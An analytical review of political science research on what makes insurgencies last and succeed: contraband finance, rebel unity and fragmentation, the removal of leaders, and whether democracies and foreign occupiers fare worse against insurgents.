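The closest test of state capacity in Lyall and Wilson's data compares great powers with other incumbents. Since the First World War, great powers have won only slightly more often, though they were usually much richer and better organized. The test is rough because great powers often fought abroad, and a strong government in London didn't give Britain many officials in Malayan villages. It also misses any revolts that strong states stopped early, so it may understate how much state capacity helps governments.

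## Do diamonds, drugs and other contraband prolong wars?

Insurgents without a generous foreign sponsor can sometimes pay for a war by selling diamonds, drugs or timber, or by taking a cut from the people who do. On most estimates, wars in which rebels raise money this way last at least twice as long as others. Studies of price changes give fairly good evidence that valuable resources also increase fighting nearby. But there is no good evidence that the money helps insurgents win.

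### Which resources can rebels use?

Income from a resource lets a rebel group buy weapons and feed its fighters even when the war is going badly. It also gives leaders a reason to keep fighting if they earn more during the war than they would after a settlement. It can split a movement, because a commander who controls a mine no longer needs the leadership's money. Resource wealth may also weaken the state, since a government funded by oil has less need to build tax offices in the countryside.

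All but the last of these effects depend on whether rebels can get at the resource. Researchers call a resource lootable if a small armed group can extract and sell it. Secondary, or alluvial, diamonds lie near the surface, often in riverbeds, and can be dug out with shovels. Primary diamonds lie in deep rock and require heavy machinery, so usually only companies and governments can mine them. *A Diamond Curse?* (Lujala, Gleditsch and Gilmore, 2005) found that secondary diamonds were associated with more civil war, especially in ethnically divided countries, and primary diamonds with less ethnic war.

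Rebels can also profit from resources they can't extract themselves. The ELN, a Colombian guerrilla group, earned millions of dollars a year by threatening oil companies. In Côte d'Ivoire, the Forces Nouvelles made millions from cocoa. Rebels can reach pipelines that run through the countryside, unlike most offshore oil.

### How much longer do these wars last?

Fearon (2004), in *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, studied 128 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. He used histories of each war to identify 17 in which the rebels relied heavily on contraband such as opium, cocaine or diamonds. With other conditions held fixed, these wars lasted about 2.6 times as long as the others, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.3 to 5 times. His model gives a typical contraband war a median length of 20 years, compared with 8 years for a war with none of the features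 he examined. The only feature that lengthened wars more was a conflict over land or resources between a minority in an outlying region and a state run by another ethnic group. In these conflicts, the state was often sending settlers to the region.

Fearon found these patterns by sorting the wars by length and looking for what the longest ones had in common. He then tested the patterns on the same wars, which may make them look stronger than they are, and he says he should have set some cases aside for a separate check. Ten of the 17 contraband wars had not ended, so he had to estimate their length. He also suspects that any rebel group that survives long enough may move into drug trafficking. If so, long wars lead to contraband finance as well as resulting from it.

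Lujala (2010), in *The Spoils of Nature*, avoided part of this problem by looking at where resources were, whether or not rebels had exploited them. Armed conflicts lasted about twice as long when the area of fighting contained gemstones, oil or gas. Country-wide measures of resources did not predict how long conflicts lasted. A government can spend oil money wherever in the country the oil comes from, so Lujala concludes that resources prolong wars through their effect on rebels rather than by weakening the state.

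However, oil and gas fields had this effect even if nobody had started producing from them. Rebels can't fund themselves with oil that is still in the ground, though they may be able to sell the right to extract it later. They may also fight longer because the oil makes the region more valuable. The government has the same reason to keep fighting, so the longer wars may not be due to the rebels alone.

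Conrad, Greene and colleagues (2018), in *Rebel Natural Resource Exploitation and Conflict Duration*, recorded whether each rebel group actually made money from a resource, and how. Their data cover 195 conflicts from 1990 to 2009, and they counted only income that contributed meaningfully to a group's ability to fight. Conflicts lasted 5.7 years on average if the rebels had such income and 2.9 years if they didn't. With other conditions held fixed, a conflict with resource income was about 42 percent less likely to end in any given year, with an interval of 20 to 59 percent. These conflicts are much shorter than the wars in Fearon's data, partly because the Uppsala data treat a conflict as over once it kills fewer than 25 people in a year.

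Conrad and colleagues argue that smuggling prolongs wars but extortion doesn't. An army can find and retake a mine where rebels extort money, whereas smugglers can change routes and goods. When French and Malian forces recaptured northern Mali in 2013, al-Qaeda's branch in the region moved its smuggling elsewhere. The data only partly support the distinction. With both activities in the same model, smuggling lowered a war's yearly chance of ending by about 41 percent and extortion by about 22 percent. The interval for extortion runs from a 49 percent reduction to a 20 percent increase, so extortion could matter as much as smuggling.

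### Why don't the two sides share the money?

Even a profitable war destroys lives and property, so both sides should be able to do better by sharing a region's income. Fearon argues that they often don't because the rebels can't trust the government to keep its promises.

Suppose a region produces income of 100 a year in peacetime. During the war, the government nets 10 a year and the rebels net nothing, and the rebels would stop fighting for 20 a year. If they start smuggling diamonds and net 40 a year, they might want 50 to stop. That would still leave the government with 50, far more than it gets from fighting. But a government that makes this offer while it is weak can break the deal once it recovers. Breaking it would gain the government 50 a year, compared with 20 under the cheaper deal, so the rebels have more reason to expect it to cheat.

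If no deal is possible, the war lasts until one side wins. In Fearon's model, its expected length in years is 1 divided by the sum of each side's yearly chance of victory. If each side has a 2 percent chance, the war lasts 25 years on average. Rebels may fight on even with no chance of winning if they earn more in wartime than they would in a peace that gave them no share of power.

Fearon presents this as a conjecture that fits the record. Evidence on how these wars end gives it little support so far, because Conrad and colleagues found no significant link between resource income and the likelihood of a peace agreement.

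### What do price changes show about cause?

Resources and war can go together without either causing the other. Ross's *A Closer Look at Oil, Diamonds, and Civil War* (2006) gives the example of weak rule of law, which may keep manufacturers away, leaving the economy dependent on raw materials, and may separately make civil war more likely. Fearon's *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War* showed that the link Collier and Hoeffler found between dependence on commodity exports and civil war is not robust to small changes in the sample. He thinks any remaining link is due to oil, but not because oil helps new rebel groups get started.

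World prices offer a better test because they change for reasons unrelated to any one district's war. Larger harvests in Brazil and Vietnam, for instance, made the price of coffee collapse between 1998 and 2003 (Dube and Vargas, *Resource Curse in Reverse*). Researchers can compare the change in violence in Colombian districts that grow coffee with the change in those that don't. If attacks rose from 10 to 14 a year in coffee districts and from 10 to 12 elsewhere, they would attribute the 2 extra attacks to the fall in price. The comparison removes the effect of anything constant about a district, such as its mountains, and of anything that affected all districts equally, such as a new president. It can still mislead if something else happened to coffee districts at the same time.

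Dube and Vargas (2009), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, applied this method to more than 21,000 episodes of violence in Colombia between 1988 and 2005. They found that coffee and oil had opposite effects:

- The price of coffee fell by 68 percent between 1997 and 2003. In the average coffee district, this led to 4 percent more guerrilla attacks, 7 percent more paramilitary attacks and 6 percent more casualties than in districts without coffee.
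- The price of oil rose by 137 percent between 1998 and 2005. This led to 13 percent more paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing district, and 27 percent more in the average district that oil passed through on its way to market.

These figures come from a draft, but the version published in 2013 reports the same pattern.

Coffee takes a lot of labor, so when its price fell, so did rural wages, and armed groups could recruit more cheaply. Oil employs few people but brings in revenue that armed groups can steal or extort from local governments. Dube and Vargas found the same split among other exports, with higher prices reducing violence for sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco but increasing it for coal and gold. They also used satellite images to check whether ruined coffee farmers had switched to coca, which could have explained the violence, and found no sign that they had.

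The coffee result supports Collier and Hoeffler's view that poverty makes rebels cheap to recruit, since a weak national government can't explain why violence rose more in coffee districts than elsewhere. The oil result is less informative about insurgents because the clearest effect was on attacks by right-wing paramilitaries, who often worked with the army against the guerrillas.

Berman, Couttenier and colleagues (2017), in *This Mine is Mine!*, found a similar effect across Africa, where violence rose near mines when the world price of their mineral went up. They studied 14 minerals and tracked violence from 1997 to 2010 in squares about 55 kilometers wide. They estimate that the long boom in mineral prices might explain up to a quarter of the average level of violence in African countries over the period. A group that gained control of a mining area was also more likely to spread the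 fighting elsewhere, which suggests that it was using the proceeds to fight. According to the American Economic Association (2017), higher prices were less likely to lead to violence in countries with less corrupt governments.

These studies are better evidence of cause than comparisons between whole wars, but they measure the amount of violence, not how long a war lasts. A price boom could increase attacks in a district without prolonging the war.

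### Does easy money attract worse recruits?

Jeremy Weinstein argues in *Inside Rebellion* (2007) that easy money can damage a rebel movement by changing who joins it. Leaders can't easily tell committed recruits from people who want a quick profit. A poor movement can offer only promises, so it attracts people who are willing to take risks now for a distant goal. A rich movement can pay recruits immediately, which attracts opportunists who rob and abuse civilians. Leaders may tolerate this because strict punishment would drive recruits away. Civilians then have less reason to help the movement.

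Weinstein compared rebel groups in Uganda, Mozambique and Peru. Uganda's National Resistance Army had few resources, kept fairly strict discipline and took power in 1986. In Peru, he compared the main Shining Path organization with its branch in a coca-growing valley, which was richer and less disciplined. The comparison is useful because both belonged to the same movement. Weinstein and Macartan Humphreys also surveyed former fighters in Sierra Leone and found that units that had attracted recruits with material rewards abused civilians more.

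Other cases suggest that wealthy movements don't always use their money to attract recruits. Dube and Vargas describe the FARC, Colombia's largest guerrilla group, as the richest in the world, yet some of its former members said they received food, clothing and occasional payments but no salary. In Sierra Leone, the Revolutionary United Front abducted many of its fighters, so its diamonds can't explain why they joined. Causation may also run the other way, since a group that civilians already hate may have to rely on contraband for lack of voluntary support.

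Weinstein's argument therefore seems more convincing as an account of a common risk than as a general rule. It is also more directly about discipline than about victory. If undisciplined recruits usually ruined a group's chances of winning, groups with resource income should win less often, but Conrad and colleagues didn't find a significant difference.

### Do resources help insurgents win?

Conrad and colleagues' data on how conflicts end suggest that resource money mainly helps rebels survive. Groups with resource income were no more likely to win, but their conflicts were significantly less likely to fade into "low activity". Smuggling income in particular seems to sustain groups that would otherwise have become too weak to fight.

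By contrast, conflicts ended sooner when rebels could obtain arms nearly as easily as the government. Conrad and colleagues suggest that such groups can threaten the government enough to win or force concessions. Money from contraband might therefore shorten a war if rebels used it to build a force that could challenge the army, and prolong it if they used it only to keep fighting.

Income can also affect how insurgents fight. Konstantin Sonin and Austin Wright found that insurgents in Afghanistan changed the timing of their attacks when their revenue changed, especially where they could spy on military bases. Colombian rebels put slightly more of their effort into conventional attacks when coca income rose. Rebels who fight conventionally win more often than guerrillas, but a small shift in tactics falls far short of fielding an army with tanks and artillery.

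Contraband may still help some rebels win, even though the data show no link between contraband and victory. Like mountains, it may keep weak groups in the data that would otherwise have collapsed, and their failure to win could hide a benefit to stronger groups. The data also stop in 2009, when the Taliban, who taxed and smuggled opium, were still fighting. They took power in 2021, but they also had sanctuary in Pakistan, and the Afghan government's main foreign ally was leaving.

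## Do united rebel movements do better than divided ones?

Many rebel movements consist of several armed organizations that compete for recruits, money and the right to speak for the same people. Contraband income can cause such splits, but movements without it split too. It isn't clear that unity itself makes rebels more likely to win, although most people who have fought in insurgencies or studied them think it does. Rebel groups that are strong relative to the government win more often, and wars with several rebel groups last longer. Governments make concessions more often to divided movements than to united ones.

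### What makes a movement divided?

*A Plague of Initials* (Bakke, Cunningham and Seymour 2012) separates three features that earlier studies of fragmentation often merged: how many organizations a movement has, how strongly shared institutions bind them, and how evenly power is spread among them.

Any of the three can change while the others stay much the same. In the early 1990s, most Albanians in Kosovo supported a pacifist party. The Kosovo Liberation Army started an insurgency in 1997, and within about a year it had taken over much of that support. The movement still had several organizations, but a different one dominated it.

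The Armenian side in Nagorno-Karabakh had as many as 50 paramilitary groups in the early years of the conflict, which began in 1988. From 1992, a wartime committee coordinated these groups and then merged them into one army, while Azerbaijan's militias stayed under rival commanders. The 1994 ceasefire left the Armenians in control, and Bakke and colleagues attribute much of that success to the Armenians' institutions. A study that only counted organizations would miss the years when the Armenian groups were working together but had not yet merged.

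### Studying one rebel group at a time

In the southern Philippines, the Moro National Liberation Front signed an autonomy agreement with the government in 1996, while two other Muslim groups went on fighting. A study that counts this as one war can record only one outcome. *It Takes Two* (David Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan, 2009) pairs each government with each rebel group it fought, giving 404 pairs in 273 conflicts since 1945. Researchers can then ask why one group won or settled when another in the same country did not.

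They rated each group as weaker than the government, about equal to it or stronger, based on its ability to fight a conventional war. They also recorded whether it had a clear central command with strong control over its fighters. The table shows how each condition changes the rate at which conflicts end, whoever wins. A figure of 2 would mean a conflict is twice as likely to end in any short period.

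| Condition | Rate of ending multiplied by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rebels stronger than the government (compared with weaker) | 3.1 | 1.5–6.2 |
| Rebels about as strong as the government (compared with weaker) | 1.4 | 0.95–2.2 |
| Rebels have a legal political wing | 1.8 | 1.1–2.8 |
| Rebels control territory | 0.6 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Another rebel group is fighting in the same conflict | 0.7 | 0.5–0.9 |
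| Rebels have a strong central command | 1.2 | 0.8–1.8 |

The figure for central command comes from a separate model that breaks rebel strength into its parts.

Stronger rebels are also more likely to win. Compared with rebels weaker than the government, those stronger than it had about 11 times the odds of winning in a given period rather than fighting on, and those equal to it had 3.6 times the odds. Both estimates are rough, with intervals of 2.7 to 43 and 1.5 to 8.9, because rebels were weaker than the government in about 90% of the data. Rebels equal to the government also seemed more likely to reach a settlement, but chance could explain that result.

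Some of the link between strength and victory may come from how the researchers judged strength. *It Takes Two* defines one component, fighting capacity, partly as the ability to win major battles, and a group that wins major battles is already much closer to winning the war.

The results on unity are less clear. Conflicts with more than one rebel group ended about a third more slowly, but the odds of a rebel victory were not detectably different. The estimated odds were 1.2 times as high as with a single group, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.4, so there could still be a substantial effect in either direction. *It Takes Two* doesn't include central command in its model of outcomes, so it can't show whether centralized groups win more often.

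The chance of a government victory fell faster over time than the chance of any other ending. After three years, a typical conflict was about equally likely to end in a government victory, a rebel victory or a formal agreement. This pattern may arise simply because governments defeat the weakest groups early, but it means that a divided movement that prolongs the war doesn't necessarily help the government.

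### Do movements with one dominant group succeed more often?

Krause (2014) argues in *The Structure of Success* that alliances matter much less than whether one group dominates. He counts a group as significant if its membership, wealth or number of seats in shared political bodies is at least a third of the strongest group's. He calls a movement with only one significant group hegemonic. A movement with several is united if they all belong to one alliance and fragmented if they don't.

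He divided the Palestinian and Algerian national movements into 17 campaigns. He counted winning a state as total success, control of territory or new governing institutions as moderate success, and recognition by the United Nations as limited success.

| Structure | Campaigns | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Hegemonic | 2 | 1 total success (Algeria, 1958–62), 1 moderate success (Palestinians, 1986–96) |
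| United | 3 | 1 limited success (Palestinians, 1974), 2 failures |
| Fragmented | 12 | 12 failures |

If the three successes had been spread at random among the 17 campaigns, the chance that both hegemonic campaigns succeeded would be about 2 percent (3/17 × 2/16). But this calculation assumes that the campaigns are independent, which is doubtful because they come from only two movements.

Krause argues that a group with no serious rival expects to run the new state, so it gains most by pursuing independence. It can also credibly promise to stop the violence. A weaker challenger may gain more from attacks that win it recruits, especially if the government retaliates against the leading group. It may also sabotage a peace deal that would put its rival in power.

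In Algeria, the FLN was the smallest of four significant nationalist groups when it began its revolt in 1954. In the first two years it killed 6,352 Muslim and 1,035 European civilians. Krause argues that its war against rival nationalists slowed the revolt. By 1958 the FLN had absorbed or destroyed those rivals. President de Gaulle then looked for a more moderate Algerian partner, found none, and negotiated independence with the FLN.

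Success could also have produced dominance, since people join the group they expect to win. Krause replies that the FLN became dominant while the French were winning militarily, and that Fatah, the leading Palestinian group, did so during one of its movement's worst periods. This answers the simplest version of the objection well, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. Capable leaders and reliable supporters might help an organization outlast both its rivals and the government.

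Schulhofer-Wohl (2015), in *Article Review 30*, questions how Krause drew up the table. Its one success by a united movement comes from a one-year campaign, in 1974. If the campaign were defined over a longer period, the movement would count as fragmented and its success would contradict the theory. He also doubts that Fatah had no serious rival from 1986 to 1996, because Hamas was growing and Gulf states cut off Fatah's funds after its leader, Yasser Arafat, sided with Iraq in 1990. If so, Israel may have negotiated partly because it feared that Hamas would soon replace Fatah. Similarly, France may have left Algeria because of the rising cost of the war, regardless of how the nationalists were organized.

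Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers fit Krause's theory less well. By the late 1980s they had killed, defeated or weakened their rivals and were governing territory, which Krause would count as moderate success. But they never won a state. After their eastern commander broke away, they lost the east in 2007 and the war in 2009. Governing territory and building institutions may therefore be poor signs that a movement is on its way to independence.

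### Why do divided movements get more concessions?

Kathleen Cunningham's *Divide and Conquer or Divide and Concede* (2011) examines movements seeking independence or more self-rule. Governments made concessions to divided movements much more often than to unitary ones, and the more divided a movement was, the more likely it was to get a concession. But concessions to unitary movements seemed to do more to settle the dispute. She concludes that governments use concessions to bargain as well as to end conflicts.

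This can be true even if Krause is right, because he and Cunningham count different things. Suppose a government gives one faction language rights and another public spending in its region. Cunningham could count two concessions, while Krause would count a failure because the movement gained no territory, governing institutions or international recognition. Krause himself suggests that divided movements may get many small concessions and hegemonic ones fewer but larger ones.

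Divided movements were also much more likely to enter civil war, Cunningham (2013) found in *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining*. She argues that a government finds it harder to tell what a divided movement would accept, or to trust that all its factions would keep a deal. Her book *Inside the Politics of Self-Determination* reports that more divided groups were more likely both to receive concessions and to fight. Some of the concessions may therefore be responses to violence rather than to division. Her data also include movements that never took up arms, so they can't show that an insurgency already at war would gain by splitting.

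### Where does cohesion come from?

Paul Staniland's *Networks of Rebellion* (2014) traces a rebel group's cohesion to the social networks its organizers belonged to before the war. Organizers usually recruit through existing parties, religious associations, student groups or families, and the structure of those networks limits the kind of organization they can build.

Staniland distinguishes ties among a movement's leaders from ties between leaders and local communities. Leaders with both can agree on a strategy and get local units to carry it out. If the leaders trust each other but have few local ties, they may lose control of distant units, and the government may destroy the group by capturing a few of them. If they have local ties but little trust in each other, the movement tends to become a loose federation of local commanders. In Kashmir, Hizbul Mujahideen built on an established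 religious and political organization and held together better than the rival Jammu Kashmir Liberation Front.

Staniland's evidence comes mainly from South and Southeast Asia. A newer data set, Foundations of Rebel Group Emergence, should make broader tests possible. Introduced by Jessica Maves Braithwaite and Kathleen Cunningham in 2020, it records which organizations, if any, rebel groups active between 1946 and 2011 grew out of. But a parent organization is only a rough sign of the ties Staniland describes, because a political party can have thousands of members who barely know each other.

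War can also change the networks a group started with. A common enemy sometimes unites a movement, as the Russian invasion of 1994 did in Chechnya, though former commanders there turned on each other after the fighting stopped. But *One for All*, a 2023 study of armed groups between 1946 and 2008, found that massive government violence against a rebel group's civilian supporters made the group more likely to fragment. Such violence can break down the relationships and shared rules that keep fighters loyal. Lyall and Wilson argue that indiscriminate punishment helps insurgents by driving people to join them, but those recruits may be joining a movement that is fragmenting.

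### Why do rebel groups fight each other?

Bakke and colleagues expect infighting to be most common in movements with many organizations, weak shared institutions and evenly spread power. They illustrate this with Darfur, Chechnya and Sri Lanka but don't test it statistically. *Shirts Today, Skins Tomorrow* (Kathleen Cunningham, Bakke and Seymour 2012) tested whether infighting rises with the number of factions, using self-determination movements between 1960 and 2008. Movements with more factions had more fighting among factions and more attacks on civilians of their own ethnic group, but also more violence against the state. The arrival of a new faction tended to prompt violence from the existing ones.

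In *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012), which draws mainly on Afghanistan and Bosnia, Fotini Christia argues that allies change sides so often because each group wants to join a coalition large enough to win but small enough to leave it a good share of power afterward. Suppose three groups have 45, 35 and 20 percent of the fighting strength, and winners divide power in proportion to strength. The smallest group would get 31 percent of the power by joining the largest (20/65) but 36 percent by joining the middle one (20/55), so it prefers the weaker partner. If that partner were about to become strong enough to win alone, the smallest group would have a reason to leave, because the partner would no longer need to share power. In Christia's account, shared ethnicity or ideology does little to prevent these switches, because leaders find a new justification for each alliance. She also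 argues that individual groups tend to split after battlefield losses that hurt some of their factions more than others.

Hanne Fjelde and Desirée Nilsson's *Rebels against Rebels* (2012) found that, between 1989 and 2007, rebel groups were more likely to fight each other where drug crops grew, where a group held territory beyond the government's reach, and where the state was weak. Fighting was also more likely when a group was much stronger or much weaker than other rebels. This only partly fits the idea that evenly spread power causes infighting. A strong group may attack because it expects to eliminate its rivals, as the FLN and the Tamil Tigers did.

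### Does removing leaders defeat insurgencies?

If cohesion depends on a few people at the top, killing or capturing them should weaken the group. Studies disagree about whether it does, largely because they compare different cases.

Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) compares successful attempts to remove insurgent leaders with failed ones. This matters if governments usually target leaders in difficult wars. Suppose a government has a 20 percent chance of winning such a war, and removing the leader raises this to 30 percent. In easier wars, governments make no attempt and win 40 percent of the time. Comparing wars in which the leader was removed with wars in which no one tried would suggest that removal lowers the government's chance of winning by 10 points. Comparing successful attempts with failed ones would correctly show a 10-point gain.

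Johnston found that governments were more likely to defeat an insurgency, and to do so sooner, after a successful attempt to remove its leader than after a failed one. Violence was also more likely to fall. The comparison is fair if luck decides which attempts succeed, for example because a leader happens to leave a building early. It is less fair if governments with better informers are more likely both to find the leader and to win the war. Failed attempts might also provoke more attacks, so part of the gap may come from the harm they do.

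Bryan Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) also found that removing leaders works, but he studied terrorist groups, many of which were not insurgencies. Groups that lost a leader were more likely to end, especially if they lost him early on. Price counted a group's end even if it came years after the leader's removal, so his result doesn't show that removal brings a quick victory.

Jenna Jordan was more pessimistic in *When Heads Roll* (2009). She found that groups that lost leaders were less likely to collapse than groups that didn't, and that older, larger and religious groups were particularly resilient. Her comparison, unlike Johnston's, is open to a selection effect that may hide some of the benefit of removing leaders. She later argued that groups with established rules, clear lines of succession and popular support can replace a leader more easily.

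Jordan's account helps explain why RAND found that hierarchies outperform loose networks, even though a hierarchy gives the government an obvious target. The Shining Path's rapid decline after Peru captured its founder, Abimael Guzmán, in 1992 suggests that a hierarchy is fragile when it depends on one person. Hamas, by contrast, won the Palestinian legislative election less than two years after Israeli strikes killed its founder and his successor within a month of each other in 2004.

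## Do democracies and casualty-averse publics lose more often?

Governments, like rebel movements, can divide under the strain of a war. Studies that compare democracies with similar autocracies haven't confirmed that democracies are especially likely to give up, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule it out. Many writers think they are, because voters turn against a war as casualties rise. There is better evidence that governments do worse when they fight insurgents in someone else's country, as many democracies have done.

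### Why the stronger side may give up first

Mack's *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) starts from the difference in what each side stands to lose. Insurgents in Vietnam and Algeria were fighting an army that occupied their homeland, but they couldn't invade the United States or France, so the stronger country would survive a defeat. Mack calls such a war total for the insurgents and limited for the stronger country.

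A government fighting for survival can put the war ahead of everything else, but in a limited war the generals have to compete with the government's other priorities for money and soldiers. Even at their peak in 1968, American troops in Vietnam made up only about a quarter of 1 percent of the American population. The United States could have sent far more, but domestic politics prevented it.

Insurgents can therefore win without destroying the other army. They need to survive and keep imposing burdens, such as casualties, higher taxes and conscription, until people in the stronger country start to ask what the war is for. The French force that the Vietnamese destroyed at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 made up only 3 percent of French troops in Indochina, but the French government lost the political ability to continue the war. The Tet offensive of 1968 was a heavy battlefield defeat for the Vietnamese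 communists, but after it Washington refused for the first time to send the extra troops its commanders wanted.

The stronger side also faces a dilemma over troop numbers. If it spreads its soldiers out to control territory, small units become easy targets, but if it concentrates them, it leaves other areas unguarded. Sending more troops would help but increase public opposition at home, which withdrawing some would calm while making the army's problem worse.

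Mack doesn't limit this argument to democracies. A dictatorship can ban protests and hide its losses, but its ruling elite may still disagree about whether a distant war is worth the money. His example is Portugal, where some younger officials cared more about closer ties with Europe than about keeping the African colonies. In 1974, just after he finished the article, Portuguese officers overthrew the dictatorship, and the colonies soon became independent. The Soviet Union also left Afghanistan without facing competitive elections.

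### Limits on casualties and brutality

Merom (2003) argues in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* that a strong army can usually defeat insurgents if it is brutal enough, but that democracies find it very hard to reach that level of violence.

In his account, this happens when three conditions hold at once. The state depends on its citizens, mainly as soldiers. An educated minority disagrees with the state about how many soldiers the state may sacrifice or how cruelly they may behave. And a free press and open politics give that minority enough influence to make the war unsustainable. Merom bases this on France in Algeria, Israel in Lebanon and the United States in Vietnam.

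He doesn't think the insurgents' greater resolve, or willingness to endure losses, explains these results. Rebels against ancient empires risked extermination, so they had more at stake than modern insurgents, yet they seem to have won far less often. The Kurds and Tibetans have suffered at least as much as the Algerians did, but they haven't won independence. Researchers can also easily argue in a circle by inferring which side had more resolve from which side won.

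These are good objections to the idea that the more determined side wins. They weaken Mack's argument less, because it is about what happens inside the stronger country once the insurgents have survived. When an empire crushed a revolt in a few weeks, its own people had no time to tire of the war.

Merom's theory assumes that brutality works, but some research has found that indiscriminate violence can backfire. It also assumes that democracies use less force against civilians, and the evidence for that is weak. His three main cases are all democracies that failed, so they can't show whether autocracies would have done better.

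### Lyall's comparison of similar incumbents

Lyall (2010), in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?*, objects that most earlier studies looked only at democracies. He used matching to compare democracies with non-democracies in the list of 286 insurgencies that he and Wilson had compiled.

In matching, a researcher pairs each democratic incumbent with an autocratic one that is similar in other respects that might affect the war. For example, the best match for a rich democracy fighting foreign-backed rebels would be a rich autocracy also fighting foreign-backed rebels. The researcher drops cases with no good match and compares outcomes among the rest. An ordinary regression can also adjust for wealth, but if nearly all the democracies are rich and nearly all the autocracies are poor, its estimate of how a rich autocracy would have done has to be extrapolated.

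Lyall found no detectable effect of democracy on who won or how long the war lasted. But matching, like regression, can't correct for conditions that nobody measured.

Other comparisons differ on whether democracies do better or worse than autocracies. Yuri Zhukov examined almost 200 insurgencies since 1804 and found democracies more likely to succeed, though the result depends on the definition of success. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defense website, calls autocracies' success rate surprising because it contradicts the American belief that a government must win popular support to defeat insurgents. Shale Horowitz reports that some studies find civil wars are shorter under authoritarian governments, while others find no difference.

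### Which governments face insurgencies?

Getmansky (2013), in *You Can't Win If You Don't Fight*, argues that regime type may have most of its effect before a war begins. Rebels have little reason to challenge a government they expect to lose to, and a government that expects to lose has reason to make concessions first. In the wars that do break out, regime type may then give neither side a clear advantage. A study of wars alone would miss this selection effect.

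She used data from 1950 to 2007 on countries with more than a million people, including conflicts with as few as 25 deaths in a year. Her most important measure is the size of a leader's winning coalition. Some people have a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the share of them whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A leader with a large coalition can't afford to bribe everyone in it, so public goods such as roads and schools are a cheaper way to keep their support.

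Among matched countries, those with large coalitions were about half as likely to have an insurgency start in a given year (95 percent interval 0.3 to 0.8 times as likely). Limits on the leader's power, such as strong courts and legislatures, had no detectable effect on whether insurgencies started.

Getmansky found no significant effect of regime type on government victory in the matched data. She counts a war as a government victory only if the insurgents ceased to exist, which happened in 40 percent of the conflicts that ended. The table shows her estimates as the chance of victory in a given year, assuming that chance would be 10 percent without the democratic feature.

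| Democratic feature | A 10% yearly chance becomes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High overall democracy score | 4.5% | 1.4–12% |
| Large winning coalition | 7% | 3–14% |
| Strong limits on the leader | 8% | 2–19% |

All three estimates suggest that democracies do worse, but all three intervals include no effect. The three measures overlap and cover many of the same wars, so their agreement adds little evidence. The study also can't rule out a large handicap, so it doesn't show that democracies are equally good at counterinsurgency. Before matching, higher democracy scores went with significantly fewer victories. Matching cut that sample from 1,151 yearly observations to 403, so the result may have lost significance partly because there was less data.

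The study is also a limited test of Mack's and Merom's arguments, for two reasons. Matching removed the United States from the main comparison of democracies and autocracies because no autocracy was similar enough in income, urbanization and education. Getmansky excluded governments that intervened in other countries' insurgencies, so the Vietnam War appears in her data as South Vietnam's war, with American help as a control variable. Her results therefore apply to governments fighting rebels at home, whereas Mack was writing about foreign powers that could withdraw.

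### Is fighting abroad the real handicap?

If democracies have fought insurgents abroad more often than autocracies have, they could have a worse record without being worse at counterinsurgency.

Suppose every government wins 50 percent of its wars at home and 20 percent of those abroad, whatever its regime. Suppose also that democracies fight 70 of their 100 wars abroad, while autocracies fight 20 of their 100 abroad. Democracies would win 29 wars (14 abroad and 15 at home), and autocracies would win 44 (4 abroad and 40 at home). The 15-point gap would come entirely from where they fought.

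Lyall and Wilson found that foreign occupiers had much lower odds of winning than other incumbents, even after controlling for regime type and several other conditions. One explanation, based on Mack's argument, is that an occupier can go home, whereas a government facing rebels in its own capital can't, so both sides there are fighting for survival.

Mack's second reason is that a foreign army can unite people who would otherwise oppose each other, and its repression may create a national movement that barely existed before. He notes an exception in Malaya, where the insurgents were mostly ethnic Chinese and most Malays didn't join them. Occupiers are less likely to speak the local language or know who is related to whom, so their poor record fits Lyall and Wilson's argument about information too. Occupiers tend to lack both will and knowledge, so it's hard to tell from statistics on who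 won how much each contributes to their defeats.

Democracy may also affect whether a government becomes an occupier. If elected leaders are more willing to start distant wars, comparing only governments that fought abroad would leave out one way democracy leads to defeat.

Mack's argument implies that autocratic occupiers should also struggle in long wars, as Portugal and the Soviet Union did, while Merom's implies that they should do clearly better than democratic occupiers because they can be more brutal. Lyall's null result fits Mack's argument better, but it is only an indirect test because it doesn't isolate occupiers.

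### Do voters make losing wars too cheap?

In *The Myth of Military Myopia* (2009), Jonathan Caverley argues that democracies fight insurgents badly because most of their voters bear too little of the burden of war. He says the average voter prefers an army that relies on expensive equipment instead of large numbers of soldiers, because richer people pay most of the taxes for the equipment and fewer voters or their children have to fight.

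Like Lyall and Wilson, Caverley thinks this way of fighting lowers the chance of defeating insurgents. But voters may still think it worthwhile, even with a small chance of success, if the war puts almost no burden on them. Caverley argues that during the Vietnam War, civilian leaders, and not only a stubborn army, favored heavy firepower because it limited the burden on voters.

Merom expects a democracy to withdraw as casualties rise, whereas Caverley expects it to keep the burden on voters low and stay, perhaps for many years, while using methods that are unlikely to work. In Caverley's account the public is neither impatient nor irrational, since others bear most of the burden.

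In his later book *Democratic Militarism*, Caverley points out that seven of the ten countries with aircraft carriers were democracies, but carriers are weak evidence of how armies fight guerrillas. Mechanization and democracy are almost uncorrelated in Lyall and Wilson's data, which counts against a general link, though their measure omits aircraft and artillery. Caverley's theory may still explain how some rich democracies fight, but it doesn't seem to describe democracies in general.

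### Goals that need the other side's consent

An incumbent's chance of success may also depend on its aims. Patricia Sullivan's *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007) covers 122 wars and military interventions by major powers since the Second World War. She distinguishes aims that a strong army can achieve by force alone, such as seizing territory or removing a ruler, from aims that require the target to change its behavior.

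Before a war, a government can estimate fairly well how many troops and aircraft it needs to overrun a capital, but it has much more difficulty judging how much suffering people will accept before they obey. Strong states are therefore more likely to underestimate what a war will require when their aims need the population's consent, and to give up when it requires more than they were willing to sacrifice. Sullivan found that major powers failed more often when they pursued such aims.

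The American war in Afghanistan illustrates the difference. The United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power within about two months in 2001. Establishing a government that could survive without the United States depended on what Afghans were willing to accept and defend, and the United States failed to do it over the next twenty years.

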